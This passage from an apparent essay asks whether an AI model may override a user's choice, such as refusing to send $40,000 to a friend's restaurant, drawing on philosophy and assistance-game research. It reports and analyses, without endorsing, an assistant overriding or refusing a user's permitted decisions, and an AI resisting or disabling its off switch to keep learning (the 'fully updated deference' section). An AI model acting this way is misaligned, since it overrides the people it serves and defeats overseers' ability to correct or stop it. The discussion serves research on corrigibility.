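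The table gives some support to deference. Adding free choice more than doubled the gain from targeting, because households knew things about themselves that the five facts left out. But this advantage depends on how little the planner knows, and with better data the planner might let a smaller share of households choose. Ida and colleagues (*Econometrica*, January 2026) also needed thousands of households to estimate averages for groups, whereas the user will decide about this restaurant only once.

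### Choices on a par, and choices that change the chooser

Better data may not help with every decision. Villiger argues that an AI system would still fail at two kinds of choice, even if it were unbiased and drew correct conclusions whenever the relevant data existed.

In one kind of choice, the options are "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose neither medicine nor philosophy would be a better career for someone, but the two aren't exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the matter. On Chang's view, she can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. An assistant can talk this through with her, but it cannot make the commitment for her.

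If that is right, overriding her in such a case can't put her on a better path, and she still loses *c* and whatever her own commitment would have added. This supports deference however good the assistant's forecasts become, but only if parity is real. Some philosophers think hard choices are hard only because we don't know enough, in which case a better predictor could settle them. Even if parity is real, many bad decisions don't involve it, such as choosing a restaurant that is bound to close within months over $40,000 in the bank.

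An assistant might also fail to recognise parity. Villiger points out that someone who has committed herself to tennis over soccer behaves the same way as someone who always preferred tennis. Villiger also thinks parity is typical of life-altering decisions, so an assistant that learned only from behaviour could conclude that one career was better for the user when the two were on a par and the choice was hers.

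The other kind of choice is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. If the user were leaving her job to run the restaurant herself, she would have a similar gap in her knowledge, and Villiger argues that an AI system can't fill it. The system can report how much people like her valued the experience, but that reflects their values rather than hers. It can also study her messages, but they don't contain her view of something she has never done.

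This matters less for the contingency objection than one might expect. Villiger asks whether the user can choose rationally by her own standards, whereas someone thinking of overriding her needs only to know how things will turn out, and a forecast based on similar people might be accurate enough for that. But Villiger also raises a problem that accuracy doesn't solve. If running a restaurant would turn a cautious person into one who loves risk, somebody has to decide how to weigh her present values against her future ones, and no prediction can settle that. An override would be easier to justify if the outcome looked bad by both sets of values.

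### Whose standard of "better"?

An assistant that claims to know what is better for its user needs some standard of what is good for her. Sunstein's Choice Engines would steer people towards what they would choose if they were adequately informed and free from behavioural biases. In Cosmos Institute's reply, McCord asks who decides what counts as a bias. A user's faith in a friend, for example, could be overconfidence, or it could be loyalty, which she values for itself. If the system classifies it as overconfidence, the standard it uses comes from the system or the company that trained it, not from her.

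McCord adds that the standard can change as a person follows a system's recommendations. Her preferences come to resemble them, so the system appears to understand her better and better. Villiger gives the example of a film recommender, which can improve its record either by learning what a viewer likes or by showing her the same kind of film until she likes it. A good record of prediction therefore doesn't establish that the recommendations matched what she wanted in the first place.

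This criticism is strongest when the user and the assistant disagree about values rather than facts. They might disagree about whether the user's planned business will ever open, for example, but hardly anyone thinks it would be good for them to lose their savings to a business that never does.

The user's own later judgment may not settle whether the assistant was right to refuse, because the refusal may have shaped that judgment. If she is glad of the refusal five years later, neither the system nor its maker has imposed that view on her. But she never saw the restaurant succeed, and she may know about its prospects only from the assistant. She may also have simply got used to the result and credited the assistant's wisdom, since Wilson and Gilbert note that people who recover unexpectedly well from something tend to credit an outside agent. She might have come to terms with the result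 if the assistant had sent the money, too. If she would have approved of either outcome, her approval can't show which was better.

If the assistant complied, her later judgment would be useful because no refusal could have influenced it, although years of the assistant's advice still might have. If people like her who made such investments usually wish, years later, that somebody had stopped them, that is real evidence for overriding her. But she could regret the $40,000 investment and still be glad that the decision was hers, so a forecast of regret alone doesn't show that she would wish someone had stopped her.

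## How does better prediction remove an AI's reason to defer?

The contingency objection also has a mathematical version, from research on keeping AI systems under human control. Researchers argued that a machine whose only goal is a person's good has reason to let her stop it because it isn't sure what is good for her, and her decisions are evidence about that. The better the machine can predict her good without that evidence, the less reason it has to wait for her decision.

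Researchers call these models assistance games. A human and a robot (meaning any AI system) both try to maximize the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. She knows her utility, but the robot has to estimate it. The results describe the best policy for a robot with this goal and don't predict how any existing chatbot behaves.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that is considering a single action. It can act at once, which gives the human utility *U*. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, which gives her *U*, or switch the robot off, which gives her 0. The robot doesn't know *U*, which may be negative, but it has a probability for each possible value. Waiting itself doesn't affect her utility.

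When the game is applied to the restaurant case, the action is refusing to send the $40,000, and *U* is how much better off the user would be if the assistant refused. The assistant overrides her if it refuses at once. It defers if it proposes refusing, tells her its forecast, and then does what she decides. The option worth 0 is sending the money without comment.

The robot's incentive to defer is

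Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is an average over the possible values of *U*, weighted by the robot's probabilities. π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows the action when it is worth *U* to her, so E[π(*U*)*U*] is the expected value to her of the robot proposing the action and waiting. The other term is the value of the robot's better alternative, either acting at once (E[*U*]) or switching off (0). The robot does best by deferring when Δ is positive and by deciding alone when Δ is negative.

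In this model, a rational human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring to her yields the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. That average can't be lower than E[*U*] or zero, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good gains by deferring, because the human will stop the action in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

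The argument assumes that her decision is connected to *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human pressing the off switch with lightning striking it. A lightning strike carries no information about whether the plan was good, so a robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to one.

Now suppose the robot is certain that *U* is 20, and the human makes mistakes, allowing such an action only 95% of the time. Acting yields 20 and deferring yields 19 on average, so Δ is −1. A robot that already knows *U* learns nothing from her answer, so deferring only exposes it to her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain of the human's utility, deferring is optimal if and only if she is rational. Their example of an irrational human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the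 child a big red off switch.

This result has the same structure as the contingency objection. The robot's only goal is the human's good. It knows what that is and she sometimes gets it wrong, so it has no reason to defer to her. Nearly everyone accepts this reasoning for toddlers, and the objection extends it to competent adults. Adults make fewer mistakes, but a "rational" human in this model makes none, and people do misjudge what is good for them.

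Most cases lie between complete certainty and complete ignorance. If the robot's probabilities for *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess, and |μ|Pr(C) is the average loss from those reversals if they were random. π′(*U*) is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better for her, so it measures how well her decisions track her own good. The formula multiplies π′(*U*) by σ², the robot's uncertainty. Better prediction shrinks σ², which shrinks the only positive term in Δ. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality in games with more players.

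### The hotel example

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can remove an AI's incentive to defer. In its example, adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot named Rob may book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. Her utility from the hotel could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so Rob can be 90% sure that she would like it.

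Booking without asking yields 40 on average, the midpoint of the range. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, she says yes 90% of the time, and in those cases the hotel is worth 45 to her on average. The other 10% of the time, she says no and gets 0. Deferring therefore yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

Next, suppose that Alice answers wrongly with probability ε, whether the right answer is yes or no. If she would like the hotel, she says yes with probability 1 − ε, which contributes 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45. If she would dislike it, she says yes by mistake with probability ε, and the hotel is then worth −5 to her on average, which contributes 0.1 × ε × (−5). The total is 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then does better by booking without asking.

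Deferring remains better at a much higher error rate when the robot is less confident. If Alice's utility lies between −40 and 60, booking yields 10, while deferring yields 0.6 × 30 = 18 if she never errs. Neth doesn't add errors to this version, but the same arithmetic gives 18 − 26ε for an error rate of ε, so deferring is better until she is wrong about 31% of the time. The table extends the calculation to two more robots. Only the 1.2% threshold is Neth's own.

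| Range of Alice's utility | Chance she would dislike the hotel | Value of booking | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 30 | 32 − 34ε | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01ε | 0.01% |

The better a robot predicts, the lower Alice's error rate must be for it to defer to her. If she answered wrongly 1% of the time with every robot in the table, three of them would defer to her and the last would not.

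All four ranges are equally wide, so the robots can predict how much Alice would enjoy the hotel with equal precision, but they differ in how sure they are that booking is right. A robot's reason to ask depends on how much it could lose by acting wrongly. A robot that knew *U* only to within 50 points, but knew that *U* was positive, would have no reason to ask.

The errors could come from a bad phone line, and Neth adds that Alice might lie, answer strategically or deceive herself. The contingency objection concerns people who report their wishes accurately but are wrong about what would be good for them. The arithmetic is the same in their case, as long as *U* measures Alice's good and not merely what she wants.

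### Listening without deferring

A robot has to take Alice's answer seriously, but it may still have reason to act against it. Suppose she is wrong 2% of the time and says no to a hotel Rob was 90% sure she would like. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance that she would dislike the hotel is now about 84%. Rob should still book it, because she would lose only 5 on average if her answer was right and would gain 45 if it was wrong, which gives booking an expected value of about 2.8.

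Neth uses this kind of case to separate deferring from learning. A robot that maximises expected utility, and is sure it will revise its probabilities correctly, never does worse on average by hearing free information before it chooses. Deferring gives it the information but takes away the choice, because it must then do what Alice says. The off-switch result makes deference look like an ordinary case of gathering evidence, and the two come apart as soon as her answers can mislead. (Some robots might not even want to listen. Neth notes that a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes can do better, by its own standard, without hearing an answer that might mislead it.)

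Rob is arguably right not to defer, since by assumption it is serving Alice better, and Neth agrees that its reasoning is acceptable if its starting probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to produce deference without first having to specify a person's preferences correctly. That advantage is lost if deference depends on having the right starting probabilities. Neth imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and allows for some error in what they tell it, it will go ahead without asking.

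The hotel example may exaggerate how fragile deference is, because Alice errs equally often whether the hotel is worth 1 to her or 90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a "noisily rational" human, who makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. If people are like that, a robot should doubt its own forecast more when it disagrees with its user about something important than about something trivial. This strengthens the case for deference most when the stakes are high, which is also when the objection is strongest. But a robot that is certain of its forecast still has no reason to defer, and people can make very large mistakes even with something as important as their savings.

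### Adding the cost of being overridden

In the off-switch game, an action is equally good for the human whether she approves it or the robot takes it without asking. In the restaurant case, the two differ by *c*, the wellbeing the user loses by being overridden. If being overruled lowered Alice's wellbeing by 5, booking without asking in the case where Rob is 90% sure would yield 35 instead of 40. Deferring would then remain better until she was wrong about 13% of the time, more than ten times the error rate Neth calculated.

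Better prediction also weakens the reason to defer less once *c* is included. With *c* at 5, the robot that is 99% sure would tolerate an error rate of about 10%, compared with 0.01% without *c*. A robot certain that the hotel was worth 50 to her would still tolerate 10%, which is *c* divided by the gain. As the predictor improves, the forecasting part of the reason to defer disappears, but the part that comes from *c* remains.

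The protection largely disappears if the robot can ask first and then ignore the answer. Suppose it is certain of a gain of 50. If Alice says yes, she gets 50. If she says no and the robot books anyway, she gets 45, whereas respecting her refusal would give her nothing. Asking is now worthwhile because it usually avoids the loss of 5 from overriding her, but deferring to a refusal is not. Similarly, if a user still wants to invest after hearing the forecast, a sufficiently certain assistant would refuse her whenever the gain exceeds *c*.

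Designers could try to preserve a robot's reason to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simulated robot a noisy observation of what its customer wanted, then varied the robot's uncertainty. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. This remedy is awkward if deference is justified by people's wellbeing, because it makes the robot worse at serving that wellbeing.

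### A robot that learns from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot starts out uncertain about what the human wants and makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and can use them to work out what the human values. It may follow each order or do something else. The paper compares it with a "blindly obedient" robot, which always follows orders.

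The main theorem in "Should Robots Be Obedient?" is that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never makes a mistake, she always orders the best available action, so the robot can't improve on her choice. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, her past orders taken together can reveal what she values better than her latest order does. For example, someone who has chosen an aisle seat on forty flights and then asks for a window seat may have pressed the wrong button. The theorem assumes that each decision is independent of the others and that the robot's starting beliefs don't rule out her true values.

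Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot chose among 10 actions at each step. Each action had 10 features, and the human's values were a set of weights on those features. The human tended to order better actions, but with some randomness. A robot that estimated the weights from her orders soon did better than an obedient one. It also became less obedient as it learned, and eventually followed her orders only when she had ordered the best action.

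When the human made more errors, the robot eventually gained more by not simply obeying her, but it learned what she wanted more slowly because her orders were worse evidence. An assistant would likewise be slower to learn what a confused user wants. If it began overruling her early, on the ground that she needed it most, it would be doing so when it knew least about her.

### When the model of her values is wrong

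The results can reverse if the robot has the wrong idea of what a person could care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model, the robot followed fewer orders than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features was much safer. The robot became more obedient than with the correct model, and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

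Missing features are so harmful because they make reasonable choices look like mistakes. Suppose an assistant's model of its user includes income, savings, leisure and stress, but not loyalty to a friend. When she tells it to put $40,000 into her friend's restaurant, the assistant can explain this only as a mistake. If she has lent the same friend money before, those loans look like mistakes too. With more records, the assistant would become surer of the weights it gives to income and savings, and surer that she is bad at pursuing them, but it would never learn that she was acting out of loyalty.

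Deference would protect her from this error, but the assistant's own calculation gives it no reason to defer, because its uncertainty is spread over the wrong possibilities. Even a well-designed assistant might say it was 99% sure and be right about the possibilities it considered, but fail to account for the ones it left out.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model of human values is missing a feature. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders (ten in their simulation) and tests, for each order on its own, whether any set of values in its model would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail the test, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. A robot using this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check works for a robot that responds to a first order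 by adopting whatever values make that order most likely. Milli and colleagues could not identify a simple test that would work for the theoretically optimal robot.

The check can't always distinguish a gap in the model from a human mistake, because loyalty and poor judgment may produce the same orders. The assistant could ask the user which was the reason, but would then have to decide how much to believe the answer.

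Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This is sensible advice for engineers, but as a defence of deference it accepts the contingency objection, because the reason to defer lasts only until the models are good enough.

### Fully updated deference

An AI that expects to learn more has a further reason not to defer, even before it has learned anything. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It begins to pursue the first. When its programmers move towards the off switch, it takes this as evidence that the first is wrong and is left with even odds on the other two.

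At this point it could pursue a compromise between the remaining two, or it could shut down and let the humans, who know which is right, carry on without it. Suppose the compromise would score 40 by whichever standard is correct, and the humans would score 60. Then the AI should shut down, even if it could have scored 90 had it known which to pursue. So far this is the same as the off-switch game, where a human who knows the goal can do better than a more capable machine that doesn't.

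But the AI may be able to avoid the shutdown, keep observing people until it knows which function is right, and then score the 90. If it can, that is better than deferring. Once the AI has "fully updated", meaning that it has learned all it can, it has no further use for human correction. Arbital points out that an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it has learned enough.

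Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model, where the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the off switch. They write that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide. A personal assistant has many other sources, which may include years of the user's messages.

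Giving the AI a doubt that no evidence can settle doesn't help either. Arbital argues that such an AI would average over its remaining possibilities and then pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. Uncertainty produces deference only if people's behaviour reveals something about the right answer, and by watching people, the AI can learn whatever their behaviour reveals.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach have a good reply. If the AI's initial hypotheses include the true utility function and it learns properly, it will know what is good for people once it has fully updated. Its refusal to shut down would then be correct by the standard everyone in the example shares. The problem of fully updated deference therefore matters only if the AI's model of human values is wrong, either because its hypotheses never included the truth or because the evidence can't distinguish the truth from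 a false alternative.

The reply offers little reassurance about AI safety, because people want an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong. A designer who suspects an error in the model has a reason to want deference, but the machine doesn't have the same reason, because it calculates from that model. Uncertainty alone therefore won't produce deference in the strong sense used in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

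The reply to the contingency objection largely restates the objection's own assumption that the AI can identify the cases where overriding the user would leave her better off. If the AI's model of her good is correct, then by the standard of her wellbeing, nothing has gone wrong when it stops deferring. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong must be relying on a reason other than her wellbeing.

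### When each side knows something

So far we have assumed that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a robot may have reason not to defer even to a human who never makes a mistake.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

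| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she has to decide whether to allow code she can't assess. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff from always asking is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash her computer. She can then also infer from a request that the code is newer.

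Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision alone without any loss. In the restaurant example, the user's decision is therefore useful evidence only while she knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't, perhaps a feeling about her friend that she has never put into words. An assistant that had learned everything she knew could decide without her. The theorem is more general than the earlier results about certainty because the better-informed party needn't know the whole truth.

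When users have partial information, telling them more can give an assistant less reason to defer to them. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot asks the human about both kinds of code if she knows only whether hers is a version 1 or a version 2. If she knows the exact version, the robot does best by asking about one kind and running the other without asking. Her extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33.

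Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when a supervisor doesn't understand a robot's warnings. A warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf bracket that its supervisor can't see. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The retrieval is therefore worth 49 to her on average, so she would approve it. Asking her first reduces the payoff by 100. If she treats the question as routine, the robot has no reason to ask, and it retrieves the item and brings down the stack. If she understands that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she stops the retrieval, which makes asking worthwhile.

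The same is probably true of an assistant that forecasts its user's life. A forecast can improve her decision only if she treats it as information. If the assistant warns her about every purchase, she will learn to dismiss its warnings, including the one about the restaurant, so advice will lose much of its advantage over refusal.

### Confidence without knowledge

A robot loses its reason to defer once it is certain what a person wants, even if it predicts badly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a human who sends a robot a set of her past choices, from which the robot estimates her utility using machine learning. If she sometimes errs and the robot's method produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, deferring is never the robot's best option, even when the estimate is wrong.

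Benavoli and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom supplied 30 slightly unreliable preferences. A robot that used only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only roughly. An assistant could therefore stop deferring because its developers chose a convenient estimation method, even if it had learned nothing about the user that would justify the change.

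The signalling version also accounts for the effort of communicating. If answering takes any effort, a robot with no uncertainty has no reason to defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it would use up her time and learn nothing from her answer. This works against *c*. A robot that never asks deprives a user of her decisions, even though asking about everything would waste her time. But in this model she generally has no incentive to lie about her preferences, since the robot is trying to satisfy them.

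Some human inconsistency may not be error. A sequel by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers a person who has to choose between options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other next week. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as a mistake and count it as evidence that her decisions are unreliable. If medicine and philosophy are on a par for someone, her wavering between them would give such a robot a reason to stop deferring to her about careers, where she arguably has the best claim to decide. The robot avoids this error if its model allows for incomparable options.

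*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some human values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, she may not have one. The robot could still become steadily more certain of its estimate as it collected evidence, and so less willing to defer, even though the function it was estimating didn't exist.

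Some researchers therefore give deference a fixed priority instead of trying to derive it from uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues do this for shutdown instructions, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience to human commands above the robot's ordinary task.

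## Does Mill have an answer that does not depend on who knows best?

In an assistance game, a robot defers because the human's decision is evidence about her own good, and it stops deferring once it has better evidence. John Stuart Mill gave much the same reason for deference. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Mill wrote that a man's voluntary choice "is evidence that what he so chooses is desirable" to him, or at least endurable. Such evidence would add little if a predictor were accurate enough. But Mill also gives two arguments in *On Liberty* (1859) that do not require the chooser to know best. He argues that people develop their faculties only by choosing, and that a person's way of living is best because it is his own.

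### Who knows, and who cares

Mill's epistemic argument is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, and has by far the greatest interest in how things turn out. Outsiders, he argued, have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false and which, even when true, they are as likely as not to misapply to the individual case.

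Calorie labels on menus are based on the general presumption that diners need help to eat less, but the help seems to go mainly to those who don't need it. Sunstein (2024), in a draft of *Brave New World?*, cites evidence that the labels change what people eat, but seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them.

Mill found similar faults in custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it, or it may be sound but unsuitable for someone with an unusual character. A predictor trained on millions of lives is much less open to the charge of narrowness, and one that knows its user well is less open to the charge of unsuitability. Mill argues in *On Liberty* that a coat won't fit a man unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. This is a strong argument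 against legislation, which applies the same rule to everyone, but a weak one against an assistant that has read years of a person's messages and is more like a tailor. The assistant still reasons from other people's cases, but so does its user when she remembers that a cousin's café did well.

Some knowledge may not exist until someone acts. McCord makes this point in the Cosmos Institute essay, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that markets use knowledge scattered among many people. In McCord's reading, people produce that knowledge by facing uncertainty, bearing the consequences and adjusting, so an AI "would have to live your life" to take over your part in producing it completely. This limits what an assistant can know about a restaurant that hasn't opened, but it doesn't show that the investor knows more, since she hasn't run the restaurant either.

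Widespread overriding could also leave the predictor with less to learn from, since it relies on the same experiments in living that Mill valued. If it stopped everyone from attempting what had failed for similar people, it would gradually lose its evidence about unusual ventures. That is a reason to let some people invest in restaurants. But the benefit goes mostly to others, and this reason protects only as many investors as are needed to keep the predictions accurate.

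Mill's claim about who cares most is harder to answer with better prediction. Caring matters partly because people who care take more trouble to get things right. Software can do that without caring, because it can spend as much computing time on one decision as somebody will pay for. But caring also gives an adviser a reason not to cheat, which accuracy alone does not provide. Sunstein describes systems that might put workers into retirement plans with high fees because the plan's provider benefits. He also asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating consumers into buying an expensive car, and it listed ten techniques. A system that knows someone's weaknesses can exploit those weaknesses as well as help correct them, so the better an assistant predicts its user, the more it matters whose interests it serves.

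This part of the epistemic argument therefore gains force as prediction improves, but it still depends on how closely the assistant is bound to its user's interests. Mill made an exception for people strongly attached to the chooser, whose interest in her wellbeing is not trifling. If good design and strict law bound an assistant to its user's interests as closely as affection binds a friend, the same exception would cover it. Mill also thought that power over others corrupts whoever holds it, and that even a genius may claim only "freedom to point out the way". His worry about corruption applies to the people who control the software, even if the software itself may have no character to corrupt.

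People also don't always take much interest in their own later wellbeing. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers gave as much weight to 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price as to a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%. In other studies buyers were quite attentive to fuel costs, and Sunstein warns that such a bias must be demonstrated in each case. But where the bias exists, a woman of thirty may care little about how she will be living at sixty.

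Mill admitted that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment is weak when she makes an irrevocable decision, without experience, about what will be best for her in the distant future. Putting savings into a first restaurant is close to such a decision. But the evidence that AI systems can predict what is good for a person is also weakest for rare and important choices, so Mill's exception reduces the investor's authority without giving the assistant more.

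### Why Sunstein keeps the opt-out

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein reads Mill and Hayek as defending freedom of choice on epistemic grounds, but the Choice Engines he proposes still leave the final choice to the user.

A Choice Engine recommends what to buy based on what a person tells it, for instance that she wants a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds. It can be more or less paternalistic. An engine for choosing a retirement plan might just list the suitable ones. A moderately paternalistic engine would make a plan with high fees harder to choose, for example by asking the worker whether she is sure or requiring several extra clicks. A highly paternalistic engine would allow only the plan it ranked best for her. Only the last clearly overrides her, though a large enough obstacle would come close.

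In the published version of *Brave New World?* (2025), Sunstein's main reason for preserving choice is that different consumers care about different things. An engine may also be too coarse or have biases of its own, and its designers may be self-interested or malevolent. An opt-out gives people some protection against all of these dangers.

But each of these reasons loses force as engines improve. A recommendation fitted to one person already allows for differences in what people want, and regulation could reduce self-dealing. Sunstein thinks the presumption in favour of freedom of choice makes a great deal of sense, but he accepts that "it is only a presumption" and may give way if the aim is human welfare and people are doing large harm to their future selves. Anyone who defends the opt-out on these grounds concedes the contingency objection and disputes only how often it applies.

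*Liberal AI* also appeals to autonomy and dignity. If dignity requires an opt-out even when removing it would make someone better off, Sunstein has a reason to keep the opt-out that better prediction can't weaken. But that reason isn't epistemic, and it isn't obviously about wellbeing.

### Learning to choose

Mill also objected to following a custom merely because it is the custom, even when it suits a person perfectly. Someone who does this makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging or wanting what is best. Mill argues in *On Liberty* that perception, judgment and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that, like muscles, they improve only with use.

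McCord bases the reply to Sunstein on this passage. Sunstein had remarked that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic but "the music is romantic", and McCord complains in the Cosmos Institute essay that Sunstein then works only with the words. Suppose a woman buys the car that a Choice Engine recommends. It may be better than the one she would have picked, but if she never weighed the alternatives or asked herself what she wanted, she got no practice at either. McCord thinks doing this once has a trivial effect. After ten years, she could still opt out of any recommendation but would no longer be able to judge when she should.

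As her judgment weakened, she would have more reason to rely on the engine, and relying on it would weaken her judgment further. The engine would also have less reason to defer to her. In Neth's hotel example, the robot stops deferring to Alice once her error rate passes a certain threshold. If McCord is right, an assistant could push its user past that threshold just by being helpful, and it would then be correct in judging that she chose badly.

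McCord's argument applies more directly to advice than to overrides, because the woman with the car agreed to everything. By the time an assistant refuses to send $40,000 to a restaurant, its user has usually done most of the work of deciding. Mill says that a person planning his own life needs observation, reasoning, judgment, activity in gathering materials, discrimination in deciding, and firmness in holding to the decision. A refusal prevents the user from exercising that firmness and from learning how the investment would have turned out. If she comes to expect refusals, she may also put less effort into later decisions. These are real losses, but an assistant that never refused anything, and whose advice she always took without thinking, might harm her judgment more.

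### What happens when the help is taken away

Experiments on students and online volunteers support part of Mill's claim. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutors on high school mathematics students (nearly 1,000 in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton). One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hint-giving version largely prevented this loss.

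The pattern is fairly common. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people performed better while they had access to AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for a series of problems and then lost it without warning. Everyone finished with three problems to solve alone. They could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

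| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could stay in by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone before they had access to AI. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

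How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The hint group did about as well as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so that choice may not account for the whole difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that later skill at logic puzzles was more closely associated with how much reasoning people had kept doing themselves than with how often they asked for help.

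These effects followed sessions of about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the effects last. The best-known evidence from longer use is a colonoscopy study described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. But only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not significantly decline.

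Judging what is good for oneself is very different from solving a fraction problem, which has a right answer that the learner can check. A decision about a restaurant may have no such answer. People in these studies also received help, usually as much as they wanted, and nobody overruled their decisions. The research makes it plausible that people lose practice when a machine does their thinking, as McCord's argument requires, but it offers little evidence about how an occasional override would affect a person who otherwise thinks for herself.

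The remedy that worked best in the Turkish schools is also awkward for an opponent of paternalism. The tutor withheld answers from students to help them learn, which is ordinary teaching. But when a competent adult asks for an answer and gets a hint, because the assistant was built to protect her reasoning, the assistant is substituting its judgment for hers about what she needs. That is mildly paternalistic, even if it is meant to help her develop, unless she consented by choosing an assistant that works this way.

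### Choosing which choices to leave

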